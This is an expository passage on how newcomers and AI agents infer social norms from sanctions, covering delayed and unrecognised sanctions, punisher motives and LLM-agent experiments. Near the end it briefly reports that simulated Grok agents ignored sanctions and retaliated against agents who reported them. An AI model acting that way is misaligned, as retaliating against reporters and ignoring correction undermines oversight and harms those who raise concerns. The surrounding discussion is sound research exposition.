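In the model of Cranefield and colleagues, an observer sanctions a violation with probability 0.99 however rare violations are. Garcia and Wei (2021), in *On social norms and beliefs*, argue that when observers have only imperfect information, a violator's expected sanction can be lowest when almost everybody complies. Economists often assume the opposite, that rarity makes sanctions harsher, because breaking a norm is most disgraceful when nobody else does it.

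Their example is a pollution standard. Society cannot see whether a given firm complies, but it receives a signal about each firm, which may be wrong. Garcia and Wei (2013), in *On Social Sanctions and Beliefs*, the working paper behind the article, set out the calculation. Let $\mu$ be the share of firms that violate the standard, $\beta$ the chance that a violator gives off an incriminating signal, and $\alpha$ the chance that a compliant firm does. After such a signal, society's belief that the firm is a violator is

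$$A = \frac{\beta\mu}{\beta\mu + \alpha(1-\mu)}$$

With $\beta = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the results match the shares of true signals in the table above. An incriminating signal makes observers about 50% sure that a firm violated when 1% of firms violate, and 9% sure when 0.1% do. In the working paper, a firm's loss of reputation is this belief multiplied by the disgrace of a known violation, which is $1-\mu$. As violations become rarer, the disgrace rises slightly but the belief falls much more. On a scale where certain exposure in a fully compliant society is a loss of 1, a violator's expected loss exceeds a compliant firm's by about 0.80 when 10% of firms violate, 0.48 when 1% do, and 0.09 when 0.1% do.

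If firms lose anything by complying, full compliance is therefore unstable in this model. Observers who are sure that everyone complies will disbelieve any signal, so the first violator loses nothing. If a firm loses 0.2 on the same scale by complying, the high-compliance outcome is stable with about 0.27% of firms in violation. More accurate signals would lower that share. In another stable outcome, every firm violates and nobody thinks worse of them for it.

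Rarity could thus reduce the evidence available to newcomers in two ways, because there are fewer violations and a smaller share of them is sanctioned. If observers sanction in proportion to how sure they are, a fall in violations from 1% to 0.1% cuts deserved sanctions by a factor of more than 50. But a norm that is burdensome to follow and enforced by unsure observers will always have a few violators, so it never becomes completely invisible.

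The argument applies to things people do out of sight, such as dumping waste or taking bribes, and has little bearing on public acts such as dropping a cup in front of a dozen people. It also requires observers to allow for how rare violations are, which not everyone does. Garcia and Wei cite experiments in which Bayes' rule was the most important way of forming beliefs, but some people gave the latest signal too much weight. In a society that takes every signal at face value, full compliance can be stable, as long as violators give off signals often enough for the risk of sanctions to outweigh the burden of complying. If signals were ever wrong, innocent people would be sanctioned. A newcomer who came across a sanction there would have particular reason to doubt it.

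### Whether one vivid sanction is enough

Hearing a librarian reprimand one reader for talking is usually enough to make another stop talking. If a single sanction can teach a norm, it may not matter much that sanctions are rare.

The likelihood ratio of 98 and the orderly behaviour that follows the sanction both give this objection some support. Suppose a visitor eats, drops the wrapper and gets shouted at. The odds of a norm against eating and of a norm against littering both rise from 0.5 to 49. Divya then sees three visitors eat, use the bin and leave without being sanctioned. The odds of a norm against eating fall to about 1/2,600, while those of a norm against littering stay at 49. Compliance with the true norm can therefore eliminate rival norms, although it cannot confirm the true one on this evidence, and compliance is common in a law-abiding society.

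A single violation signal can fit many candidate norms. On a graph with 35 nodes, the size that Cranefield and colleagues used, suppose an agent walks from A through B to C, stops there and receives a signal. The signal is evidence for a ban on entering C, a ban on going to C directly from B, and bans on reaching C at any time after A or after B. Because the path has ended, it is also evidence for an obligation to visit each of the 32 nodes that the agent missed. The signal raises the odds of all 36 candidates by the same factor of 98, and there are other candidates besides these. Unpunished paths will eventually rule out most of them, leaving whatever the sanctioned agent did, or failed to do, that nobody else has got away with. If the only visitor who littered was also the only one who walked on the grass, watching more orderly visitors will not show which was the offence.

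Starting odds of 0.5 are also generous for a newcomer who considers hundreds of possible norms, few of which can be real. If a candidate norm starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, one sanction raises its probability to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 91%. Vividness helps here if vivid signals rarely occur without a violation. Cranefield and colleagues mention a policeman issuing an infringement notice, from which an onlooker can infer that someone has broken a rule, even without knowing which one. If such a notice has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unrelated to a norm, the likelihood ratio is about 9,800, and a single notice raises the odds about as much as two shouts.

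One sanction can be enough if the newcomer can trust it and has seen plenty of other people do the innocent parts of what the offender did. She may still have to watch 3,000 visitors before she sees a sanction. An agent also has to use the evidence well, which current language models often fail to do. In Li and colleagues' tests, every violation drew a sanction, so a single unpunished move should have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to drop its false belief about keeping away from other groups. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 of the 200 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norms and being sanctioned.

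## Delayed sanctions: finding the act that caused them

When Divya finally sees a sanction, it may be for something that happened much earlier. If someone shouts at a visitor ten minutes after he drops a cup, he may have eaten, fed the ducks and walked across the grass in the meantime.

### Why sanctions come late

Some sanctions are late because nobody notices the violation at first. Suppose a park keeper finds the cup an hour later and shouts at the visitor, who is leaving. The keeper is reacting to what he has just found, so seeing him pick up the cup gives a newcomer a better clue than anything the visitor did in the last few minutes.

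Procedures also delay sanctions. The police have to look up a number plate before they send a speeding ticket, and a club's committee might discuss complaints only at its monthly meeting. These delays can be long, but they are often regular.

If members gradually exclude somebody by inviting them less and less over several months, a newcomer has no clear date from which to count back, and several violations may have contributed. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu and colleagues mention a related problem with reputation. When one agent lowers its opinion of another, onlookers may not be able to see the change because it happens inside the first agent.

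A prompt sanction for breaking an obligation can look late. A customer who ordered an hour ago and hasn't tipped has not broken the norm yet, because he can still tip on his way out. If the waiter shouts at him as he leaves without tipping, the sanction is prompt, and a newcomer who looks for an offence during the meal won't find one. Similarly, in Cranefield and colleagues' model, an agent breaks an obligation to reach a place "eventually" only when its path ends without reaching it, even if the condition that triggered the obligation came near the start. Other obligations have a deadline, such as paying within a certain period after an online purchase. A newcomer who doesn't know the deadline can't tell when the violation happened.

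### Short windows and long windows

The park agent looks only at the last few acts before each sanction. Suppose its window is three acts, and bystanders in one park shout at litterers five steps after they litter. The littering always falls outside the window, so the agent never considers a norm against it, however many sanctions it sees. People usually walk on after dropping their rubbish, so the agent will instead consider a norm against moving. A neighbour can tell it that moving is allowed, but it won't ask about littering, because littering isn't on its list of candidates.

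A wider window would include the littering, but also much else. With three kinds of act, a window of three allows 39 possible sequences (3 of one act, 9 of two and 27 of three), and a window of ten allows 88,572. Savarimuthu and colleagues ran their system with up to 24 kinds of event, for which a window of ten would allow about 66 trillion sequences, although the threshold means the agent does not have to test them all.

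A wider window also lets more innocent acts pass the threshold. Suppose one of ten kinds of act is forbidden, and visitors choose all their acts at random apart from the violation itself. A particular innocent act will then appear in 19% of three-act windows that contain the violation, but in 61% of such ten-act windows. The agent's threshold starts at 50%, so given enough sanctions, it would reject all nine innocent acts with the short window and accept all nine with the long one.

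The agent could raise its threshold to 100% and wait for more sanctions. With a window of three, after four sanctions the chance that any innocent act came before all of them is below 5%. A window of ten requires eleven sanctions. In the earlier example, where one visitor in 1,000 drew a visible sanction, Divya would have to watch about 11,000 visitors on average with a window of ten, compared with 4,000 with a window of three.

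The extra sanctions help only if the episodes vary. If everyone who litters has just eaten, they cannot rule out eating as the cause. Divya still needs to see people who eat and then use the bin, and when sanctions are delayed, she has to follow these people for longer to be sure that nobody shouts at them.

In *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time*, Gong, Pacer and colleagues (2025) describe the same dilemma in causal learning generally. If people check for an effect too soon, it may not have happened yet, and if they wait too long, other causes have had time to interfere. Someone looking for the cause of their recurring stomach aches could reach different conclusions from the same events, depending on how many hours after each meal they include. Gong and colleagues propose modelling the delays instead of dividing time into windows.

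### What a delayed signal is worth

Cranefield and colleagues assume that any sanction comes immediately after the violation. If sanctions are late, their formula counts each one as evidence against the norm it enforces, so more data makes the error worse. Suppose a visitor litters and a bystander shouts at him five steps later, while he is feeding the ducks. The formula treats the littering as an ignored violation, which divides the odds of a norm against littering by about 50. Those odds do not recover after the shout, because the formula links it to feeding the ducks instead and multiplies the odds of a norm against that by 98.

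Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the assumption would require a more complex likelihood that considers how signals might match past violations. The number of possible matches grows quickly. If a learner sees five violations and then five shouts, and any shout could be for any violation, there are 120 ways to pair them all. If some violations may also have gone unpunished and some shouts may have been unrelated, there are 1,546 possible matches.

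The simplest case, with one violation and one signal, is easy to work out. Suppose that a sanction is equally likely to come at any of the next $D$ steps. As before, $q = 0.9801$ is the probability that somebody sees and sanctions a violation, and $r = 0.01$ is the probability of unrelated punishment at any step. A visitor litters once, and exactly one signal follows within the $D$ steps. If the norm holds, the signal is either the sanction, which had a probability of $q/D$ of coming at that step, or an unrelated punishment after a violation that nobody sanctioned, with probability $(1-q)r$. If there is no norm, its probability is just $r$. The silence at the other steps is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is

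$$\frac{q/D + (1-q)\,r}{r} = \frac{q}{Dr} + (1-q)$$

With $D = 1$ this gives 98, as before, and with $D = 10$ it gives 9.8. Two sanctions at $D = 10$ provide about as much evidence as one immediate sanction. With $D = 100$ the ratio is 1, so a single signal is no evidence, because a newcomer should expect about one unrelated punishment in 100 steps anyway.

The same factor applies to every kind of act that fits the window equally well. If the visitor ate once, littered once and fed the ducks once in the ten steps before the shout, the odds of each prohibition rise by a factor of 9.8.

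Silence is as informative when sanctions are delayed as when they are immediate. If all $D$ steps pass without a signal, the odds still fall to about 2% of their earlier value. The only difference is that the learner has to wait longer before it can count the violation as ignored.

These figures depend on how unpredictable the delay is. The table compares five ways sanctions might be timed, assuming the learner knows the timing and has a complete record.

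| When the sanction comes | One signal multiplies the odds by | Acts that could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 98 | the latest act |
| Always exactly 50 steps later | 98 | the act 50 steps earlier |
| At a review every 10 steps | 98 | any act since the last review |
| At any of the next 10 steps | 9.8 | any act in the last 10 steps |
| At any of the next 100 steps | 1 | any act in the last 100 steps |

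A sanction that always comes 50 steps after the act is as informative as an immediate one, and much more informative than one that comes unpredictably within the next ten steps. A monthly committee review falls in between. Someone who knows when the committee meets can be fairly sure that a reprimand on that day is a sanction, but still has to work out which of the month's acts it was for. Gong and colleagues use a similar Bayesian analysis to explain why people prefer causal explanations with short, reliable and predictable delays.

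A newcomer doesn't usually know how long after a violation the sanction will come. If Divya already knows that the park forbids littering, she can time how soon people shout after someone litters, and use that delay to look for other norms. But different norms may have different delays, since a shout comes sooner than a letter from the council. If she knows no norms yet, she has to work out both the norm and the delay from the same few sanctions.

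### How people cope with delay

Psychologists have studied how well people connect effects with earlier causes, though usually with buttons and lights instead of norms. In an experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989), participants pressed a key that made a triangle flash on a screen 75% of the time, after a delay of 0 to 16 seconds. The longer the delay, the less effective they thought the key was. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2012) reports that when the delay was four seconds or more, these participants could not distinguish the task from one in which pressing made no difference. Its own experiment used a similar task with 91 students and delays of 0, 2 and 5 seconds, and the results agreed with the earlier findings.

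The design of these experiments accounts for part of the difficulty, so people may be able to learn more from late sanctions than a four-second limit would allow. Participants could press whenever they liked, so they might press again while a flash was still on its way. The flash then seemed to follow the second press, and the first seemed to have failed. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, argue that such procedures confound delay with weaker evidence that pressing causes the flash.

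Their own two experiments showed that the effect of a delay depends on how long people expect the cause to take. Buehner and May (2004), in *Abolishing the effect of reinforcement delay on human causal learning*, then completely eliminated the delay's harm to learning with a subtle change to the instructions. This fits the calculation above, in which a known delay does not impair learning, although people who know roughly what delay to expect may still face some uncertainty.

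When people don't know what caused a delayed effect, they tend to blame the last thing they did. In the experiments in *Human Causality Detection and Judgment With Unsignaled and Signaled Delayed Outcomes* (Reed, 2024), participants clicked on two coloured circles, only one of which could make a triangle flash, and then had to identify it. When the flash came about three seconds late, 75% of their choices matched the circle they had clicked last. The last click was a poor guide, because it was on the working circle in only about 9 out of 16 trials.

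In the same experiment, a row of Xs that filled the delay made participants more accurate, and only 62% of their choices then matched the last click. In a second experiment, with 120 participants, showing the Xs for just the first second improved accuracy about as much as showing them throughout. Most of the people who started the first experiment dropped out, and Reed notes that they tended not to be learning the task, so the results may overstate how well people do this.

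A brief marker could help with sanctions too. When a speeding ticket arrives two days late, a driver who saw the camera flash can connect the ticket with that moment. In the park, a bystander could frown at once and complain to the keeper afterwards, though this helps only a newcomer who notices the frown.

People can also learn across much longer delays when there is little else to confuse them. Zhang and Rottman (2023), in *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, asked participants to imagine taking a medicine that might improve or worsen their pain. Once a day for 16 days, participants learned on their phones whether they had taken it. Depending on their group, they found out whether they were in pain either immediately or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later. The medicine and the pain were both present or both absent on 12 of the 16 days in one version of the task, and on 4 in the other.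 The 200 participants analysed learned more slowly with longer delays, but by the end all four groups had learned the relation about equally well.

These participants had only one possible cause to consider, whereas Reed's had two and were misled within seconds. The comparison suggests that what happens during a delay harms learning more than the delay itself. However, Zhang and Rottman also had their participants write short stories to help them remember each event, which could account for some of the difference. A newcomer in the park has neither advantage, because she has many acts to choose from and nobody has told her to remember the one that will matter.

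### What can change in the meantime

A newcomer's visit may be too short to include both the violation and the sanction. Suppose Divya spends 100 steps in a park where every act of littering draws a shout 50 steps later. She will see both the act and the shout only if the litter falls in the first half of her visit. During that half, she also hears shouts for littering that happened before she arrived. In the second half, she sees people litter but leaves before anyone shouts at them. If she counts these acts as ignored violations, they will nearly cancel out what she learned from the first half. She should count a violation as ignored only after the longest plausible delay has passed, so she may have to disregard much of what she saw towards the end.

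The offender may also leave the observer's vicinity before being sanctioned. Savarimuthu and colleagues' agent records what another agent does only while that agent is nearby. Suppose a visitor litters at the fountain and someone shouts at them only when they reach the gate. An observer who stays at either place sees only one of the two events. The two observers could work out the norm by sharing what they saw, but neither could do so alone.

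The norm may also change before the sanction arrives. In one of the park simulations, the norm against littering disappeared within about 36 steps after the only punisher left. If the punisher had issued a fine just before leaving and it had taken 50 steps to arrive, an onlooker would have learned a norm that no longer existed. A new norm causes the opposite problem, because violations seem to go unpunished until the first sanctions arrive. A newcomer who sees an act go unpunished and later sees the same act punished can't easily tell whether the norm is new or the sanctions are slow.

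A longer memory solves only some of these problems, because it keeps more innocent acts on record along with the violation. Savarimuthu and colleagues also warn that linking a sanction to a much earlier act takes a lot of computation. They suggest that an agent could save space by recording only key events, which would give it a coarser but longer history. However, an agent that doesn't know the norms can't be sure which events are key. It could reasonably guess that unusual acts are, since violations are rare where most people comply, and store only totals for common acts such as eating. This would work badly where violations are common, as in a park where half the visitors litter.

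A delayed sanction is easier to trace to the act that caused it if it names the offence. A speeding ticket gives the offence, time and place, so the driver doesn't have to think back over two days. A bystander can do the same by shouting "Pick up your cup!", even if the visitor dropped it an hour ago. The visitor may still be unsure what was wrong if the words are ambiguous, since "You can't leave that there" could be an objection to the litter or to the spot. Onlookers can learn from the explanation only if it reaches them too. The ticket goes to the driver's home, so a newcomer watching the road sees at most the camera flash.

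## Unrecognised sanctions: when the newcomer does not know the signal

A newcomer learns nothing from a sanction, even an immediate one, if she doesn't recognise it. Suppose Divya, who is new to a park, sees a visitor drop a cup and a woman on a nearby bench turn her back on him. If the park's regulars rebuke people by turning away, Divya has missed a violation signal without knowing it.

### A ready-made list of sanctions

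The park agent doesn't have this problem, because its designers gave it a list of sanctions (yelling and head-shaking). In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that the agent knows these from past experience, and admit that categorising an event as a sanction "is a difficult problem". They suggest using software that detects emotions from an avatar's face, messages and emoticons. Such software could miss other sanctions they mention, such as refusing to deal with a violator or lowering its reputation, because neither has to involve visible emotion.

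Cranefield and colleagues make the same assumption and defend it by arguing that people who see somebody shouting or gesturing angrily at another person understand that he is displeased, even if they can't hear the conversation. Anger may be recognisable almost anywhere, but their other example, a policeman issuing an infringement notice, is recognisable only to someone who already knows what police officers do.

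Cranefield and colleagues also criticise an earlier method for assuming that an observer can already interpret what other agents say about norms. They object that a newcomer may not know why others are sanctioning someone. Their own method faces a similar objection, because a newcomer may not even recognise that others are sanctioning someone.

### How well people read anger

Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015), in *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, tested whether people can use anger to learn an unfamiliar norm. Their 1,135 participants in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States imagined being guests at a traditional tea ceremony. They saw three photos of group members drinking. In the first two, the drinkers held the cup the same way, for example with both hands, and the others looked on with neutral faces. In the third, the drinker held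 it differently, and the others looked angry, sad or neutral. Participants then described how they or an acquaintance should act to fit in.

Angry faces were the clearest signal overall. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the extent of the violation at 3.8 on average when the group looked angry, 3.2 when it looked sad and 2.2 when it looked neutral. But many participants did not learn the norm. Across all three expressions, 48% of participants in Germany described it correctly, compared with 30% in Israel, 29% in the United States and 15% in Greece. The Greek participants were about as sure as the Germans that somebody had broken a norm, but they were much less likely to know which one. They also treated sadness and anger as equally strong signs of a violation.

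The differences between countries may partly reflect who took part, because the four samples differed in more than nationality. For example, the Israelis took part in a laboratory, while the Americans came from an online marketplace for paid tasks. The results still give Cranefield and colleagues some support, because people could tell from anger that something was wrong, but this support does not extend to sanctions that show no emotion.

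### Needing the norm to see the sanction

Divya may need to know that the visitor did something the regulars object to before she can recognise the turned back as a sanction. But she needs to recognise their sanctions to find out what they object to. This is circular, and unlike a delay or a shortage of violations, it doesn't go away if she watches for longer.

*Making Sense of Sanctions* (Neumann and Lotzmann, 2021) examines this problem in the violent collapse of a criminal group. Neumann and Lotzmann point out that a sanction, described purely as behaviour, is a form of aggression, and people have to interpret it to recognise it as a sanction. For example, a gang member who is beaten might conclude that he has broken a rule, or that a rival is trying to get rid of him. If he mistakes a sanction for a rival's attack, he may retaliate when he should have complied.

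Neumann and Lotzmann argue that people can recognise sanctions only if there is a normative authority, somebody whose punishments they understand as enforcing norms. In a state with a monopoly on violence, that authority is fairly clear. A criminal group has no such structure, so its members' interpretations of punishment remain ambiguous and prone to error. On this account, some social order has to exist before sanctions can work, whereas theories of norms often use sanctions to explain how social order arises. Neumann and Lotzmann therefore built an agent-based model, a simulation of many interacting individuals, to study the conditions under which a normative authority emerges.

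Newcomers can recognise some sanctions by the authority of the person who gives them. If Divya can identify the park keeper by his uniform, she can treat his reprimands as sanctions before she knows any of the park's norms. This doesn't help her recognise sanctions from other visitors, who don't wear uniforms.

### Random and systematic misses

Missing some sanctions is not a serious problem if the misses are random. Suppose the park has one norm against littering and another against jumping the queue at the drinks fountain. The regulars enforce both equally often, and Divya recognises half of all sanctions.

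If the newcomer misses sanctions at random, she recognises half of the sanctions for each norm. Under Cranefield and colleagues' formula, each sanction she recognises still multiplies the odds of the norm by 98. If she knows that she misses half, a violation without a visible sanction only halves the odds, instead of dividing them by 50. She has to watch for about twice as long, but she will learn both norms. Even if she believes that she misses nothing, ten violations, five of them followed by sanctions she recognises, will multiply the odds by about 28.

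Suppose the regulars shout at litterers but respond to queue-jumpers with cold silence, and Divya recognises only the shouts. She still recognises half of all sanctions, and she quickly learns the norm against littering. But whenever someone jumps the queue, the regulars seem to her to ignore it. After three such cases, her odds that there is a norm against queue-jumping fall from 1:2 to about 1:250,000, and seeing more cases makes her more certain of the wrong conclusion.

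Cranefield and colleagues use a single symbol for every signal and the same probability of a sanction for every norm. A learner could lower that probability to allow for random misses, but this would not represent a society in which some norms have visible sanctions and others do not. A safer approach would allow for the possibility that Divya can't see the sanctions for a particular norm at all. If she gives this a probability of 20%, the odds that the norm exists can't fall below a fifth of their starting value, however many violations seem to be ignored. She would still not learn the norm against queue-jumping, but she would remain unsure about it and might ask somebody.

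### How people sanction in daily life

Sanctions that are hard to see are common. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 people in the Netherlands to report daily for two weeks on norm violations they had experienced or seen. Participants told somebody else about the offence in the offender's absence in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided them in 35%. They could do more than one of these. Even when they were present at the violation, they confronted the offender only 43% of the time.

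Participants were more likely to gossip about or avoid an offender, and less likely to confront them, the more morally wrong they thought the act was. People with less power than the offender also confronted them less often. Molho and colleagues explain both results by the risk of retaliation. A newcomer who recognises only confrontation may therefore learn the norm about paper cups before more serious norms, and may overlook norms that apply mainly to powerful people. The data are self-reports from one country, but they suggest that such newcomers would miss sanctions for some norms more often than for others.

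A newcomer who hears gossip could learn more from it than from a shout. A person complaining about an offender will usually mention the offence, so the listener doesn't have to guess which act it was. But people may be reluctant to gossip with a stranger, and an artificial agent that monitors only public behaviour will miss the gossip.

A list of sanctions that works in one society may also fail in another. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate possible responses to behaviour such as listening to music through headphones at a funeral. On average, participants rated an angry remark highest in 26 countries and doing nothing highest in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, gossip was the highest-rated sanction. Avoiding the offender was the highest-rated sanction only in Thailand.

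In countries where people considered physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they tended to consider gossip more appropriate, so countries did not simply differ in how strict they were. People also reported using a sanction more often in countries that rated it as more appropriate. The participants were convenience samples, but differences between students and non-students in the same country, and between people in different cities, were usually much smaller than differences between countries.

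A newcomer who moves from a country where people confront offenders to one where they gossip could therefore wrongly conclude that the new country has fewer norms. But if she learns that silence can be a sanction, she may see disapproval where people have just chosen to ignore a minor offence. Many of these participants thought ignoring such an offence was the best response.

### What a punishment reveals about the punisher

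A newcomer may recognise a punishment and still learn no norm from it, because the punisher may be acting out of spite or self-interest. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) studied how people account for such motives. Their participants read about invented societies in which, for example, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of his "jats". The unfamiliar words prevented participants from relying on norms they already knew.

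Radkani and colleagues propose that observers imagine how the authority chose its response and then reason backwards. In the model, the authority values a response $a$ according to the weighted sum

$$U(a) = \alpha_{\text{self}}\,U_{\text{self}}(a) + \alpha_{\text{target}}\,U_{\text{target}}(a) + \alpha_{\text{justice}}\,U_{\text{justice}}(a, w)$$

where $U_{\text{self}}$ is what the authority gains or loses, $U_{\text{target}}$ is the effect on the person punished, and $U_{\text{justice}}$ is how well the response fits the wrongness of the act, $w$. The weights $\alpha$ represent the authority's selfishness, its bias for or against the target, and its concern for justice. The observer sees only the response, and has to infer the three weights and the wrongness together. A harsh punishment could mean that daxing is very wrong, or that the authority dislikes the person who daxed.

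Participants' judgements fitted this model well. When they knew the authority cared about justice, they took punishment as evidence that the act was wrong, and harsher punishment as evidence that it was worse. They learned much less when they read that the authority did not particularly care about justice. They learned more from a punishment by the target's ally than from one by a competitor, since an ally has less reason to punish an innocent person. If they already believed the act was harmless, they mostly concluded that the authority was biased.

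More punishments did not always resolve the disagreement. In the last experiment, participants saw the authority harshly punish four people for daxing over four consecutive days. Those who had been uncertain about daxing but trusted the authority came to agree with those who had thought from the start that it was wrong. Those who had first believed it harmless were still about two points away from them on a seven-point scale.

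A shout is much weaker evidence of a norm when the observer suspects the shouter's motives. Suppose Divya thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular regular is hostile to a visitor and would shout at him 90% of the time, whatever he did. If the regular is not hostile, the probabilities are those of Cranefield and colleagues. One shout then multiplies the odds of a norm by about 10, instead of 98. A second shout by the same regular at the same visitor raises the total only to about 12, because a hostile person would probably shout twice. If the second shout comes from a different regular, whom she suspects independently, the total is about 96.

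Cranefield and colleagues treat unrelated punishments as noise that is equally likely after every step, so one person with a grudge would convince their learner that a norm exists. The same problem arises in the park simulation, where an agent may punish others for breaking a rule that nobody else holds. A man who hates whistling and shouts at everyone who whistles will produce a regular pattern of sanctions. Divya would do better to count the different people who object to whistling than the objections she hears.

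### A newcomer that receives only "No response."

In the community that Wynn and colleagues built, the only sanction is the uninformative reply "No response." Two agents running on GPT-5 nano discuss difficult multiple-choice questions and follow a hidden norm about how to write their messages. A newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, joins them for 50 questions. It only watches at first, then takes part more and more often. When it follows the norm, it receives reasoning that helps it answer correctly.

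The researchers used 48 norms. Most were arbitrary, so that the newcomer could not know them from its training. Some required a symbol or a fixed phrase, and others replaced an ordinary word with an invented one or limited message length.

The newcomer that had only a record of past debates never reached 30% accuracy on the questions. Its instructions told it to find constructive ways of restoring the discussion if others were unwilling to engage, but did not tell it that a refusal might be due to a norm. The component that the researchers added, called a normative module, edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

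- **Direct Edit** makes the newcomer's message resemble transcripts of other conversations. Its instructions mention neither norms nor refusals.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in a sentence or two and then applies it. Its instructions explain that members give unhelpful responses to those who don't follow the norm.
- **Contrastive** compares members' messages with those for which the newcomer was refused an answer, after checking which replies actually address the question.
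- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what the newcomer believes about the norm, what each member seems to believe, and whether that member is enforcing it.

Direct Edit was the most successful, with 61% of messages following the norm on average. The results of Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model that ran it, ranging from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B. More elaborate reasoning about the other agents did not help much. In a separate test on six norms, the Theory of Mind module followed the norm 20% of the time, and versions that added confidence scores, further inferences about the others' beliefs, or both reached at most 21%.

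Direct Edit's success suggests that a newcomer in this society could do quite well by copying its members, without understanding that "No response." was a sanction. The other three modules received help with recognising sanctions, much as the park agent received its list, but did worse on average. The newcomer with only a record came closest to having to recognise sanctions without help. But it also lacked the editing step, so the experiment does not show how much of its failure came from misunderstanding the refusals.

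Some norms were also much harder to follow than others, as these averages across modules and models show.

| What the norm required | Example | Messages that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a symbol or fixed phrase | include a star | 61% |
| Using a word a minimum number of times | "result" at least twice | 42% |
| Controlling the whole message | exactly three paragraphs | 32% |
| Replacing one word with another | "velmish" for "a" | 30% |
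| Using a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Part of the difficulty was in following the norm, because language models are bad at counting words while writing. But results could also differ widely between equally difficult norms. With Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B, 62% of messages began with the invented word "gramblix" when the norm required it, but only 2% began with "zorbax" when the norm required that. If the system had learned to identify what the community enforces, the choice of nonsense word should not matter so much.

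### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one member also wrote in lower case and another used many exclamation marks. The newcomer should have adopted only the smiley face. But systems that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The modules designed to pay attention to sanctions reduced this copying somewhat but did not eliminate it.

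The modules' descriptions show that they misidentified the norms and did not just edit carelessly. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. The Theory of Mind module correctly identified this, but also listed a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements, and invented a purpose for each. In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module wrote that every message had to contain "velmish".

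A newcomer that can't recognise sanctions can reasonably copy everything if copying is easy. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying burdensome by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving members habits such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Although the newcomer and its module were both informed of the limit, nearly all the systems did much worse at answering the questions and at following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for this purpose, both measures fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with studies of children, who also copy pointless actions because they take them for norms, but copy less when copying is burdensome.

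A careful newcomer could have separated the norm from the habits in two ways. It could have compared the members, since each habit belonged to an individual and only the norm applied to everyone. It could also have left out one behaviour at a time and watched for a sanction. In the community with the lightning bolt, four messages that each omitted one of the four suspected requirements would have settled the question, and only one would have drawn a refusal. Wynn and colleagues call for systems that check whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a given behaviour. This works only once the newcomer understands that a refusal is a sanction.

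An agent may also recognise a sanction and carry on regardless, a problem that better recognition would not solve. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town of Grok agents did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. Offenders did later target those who had reported them, which suggests that they had noticed the sanctions.

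### How a newcomer could learn the signals

A newcomer could learn what a signal means from what happens after it. Suppose Divya notices that a regular sometimes clicks his tongue at other visitors. After a click, 60% of visitors stop what they are doing or pick something up, compared with 5% at other times. She can infer that the click is probably a demand to stop, even if she knows none of the park's norms. Exclusion also has consequences that a newcomer can observe without understanding the accompanying gesture. The newcomer in the debates, for example, could have noticed that it received useful reasoning after only some of its messages.

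This method works best when the offender understands the signal and responds quickly. Gossip may take weeks to change how people treat an offender, which makes its meaning as hard to trace as that of a delayed sanction. Offenders who ignore sanctions may show no change in behaviour to learn from. Visitors might also stop what they are doing because of a greeting or a warning of danger, so Divya would have to compare several occasions, which takes a long time if violations are rare.

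A newcomer can also infer signals and norms together, using what they know about one to learn about the other. Suppose Divya has learned from the shouting that littering is forbidden, then notices that a tongue click follows 6 of 10 acts of littering but only 2 of 200 other acts. A click is about 60 times as likely after littering, which suggests that it is another sanction. If she later hears clicks when visitors feed the ducks, she has evidence of a norm against feeding them, even though nobody enforces it by shouting. Observers in the model of Radkani and colleagues similarly infer wrongness and motives together, but they already know that the response is a punishment. A newcomer would have to treat that as uncertain too.

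Joint inference needs a starting point, because a regular connection between an act and a response does not show whether the response is hostile. If people clap whenever somebody sings in the park, a newcomer who doesn't know what clapping means could infer a norm against singing. Anger, a visible authority or a norm the newcomer already knows can provide a starting point. But an early mistake can lead to others. If Divya wrongly believes that eating is forbidden, she may decide that "Enjoy your meal" is a reprimand, and then infer other norms that don't exist when she hears people say it.

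Where designers control the society, they could agree on a common format for sanctions. For example, every agent in an online market could attach the same label to a refusal that punishes a violation, so that a newcomer would not confuse the refusal with a technical fault. The label would not have to cause harm. In experiments reported in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected harmless punishments that communicated a message to be as effective as harmful ones. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the offender could work out what the punisher meant.

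A common format for labelling sanctions would solve only the recognition problem. The agents in NormGym saw an unmistakable mark after every violation and still often failed to work out the norm. A malicious agent could also attach the label to a refusal that has nothing to do with norms, so a newcomer would still have to consider the sender's motives. Members who punish offenders through gossip or avoidance to escape retaliation also have good reason not to label these sanctions.

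## Learning norms from what people avoid and what they always do

A newcomer who can't rely on sanctions can look instead at how people behave when they comply. She can suspect a prohibition when people never take an available option, and an obligation when they never skip a step they could skip. Suppose the shortest way from the drinks fountain to the gate crosses a lawn, and Divya watches 200 visitors walk round it. Nobody shouts at anyone, but she has reason to suspect a norm against walking on the grass. If every customer in a restaurant leaves a tip, she can suspect that tipping is obligatory.

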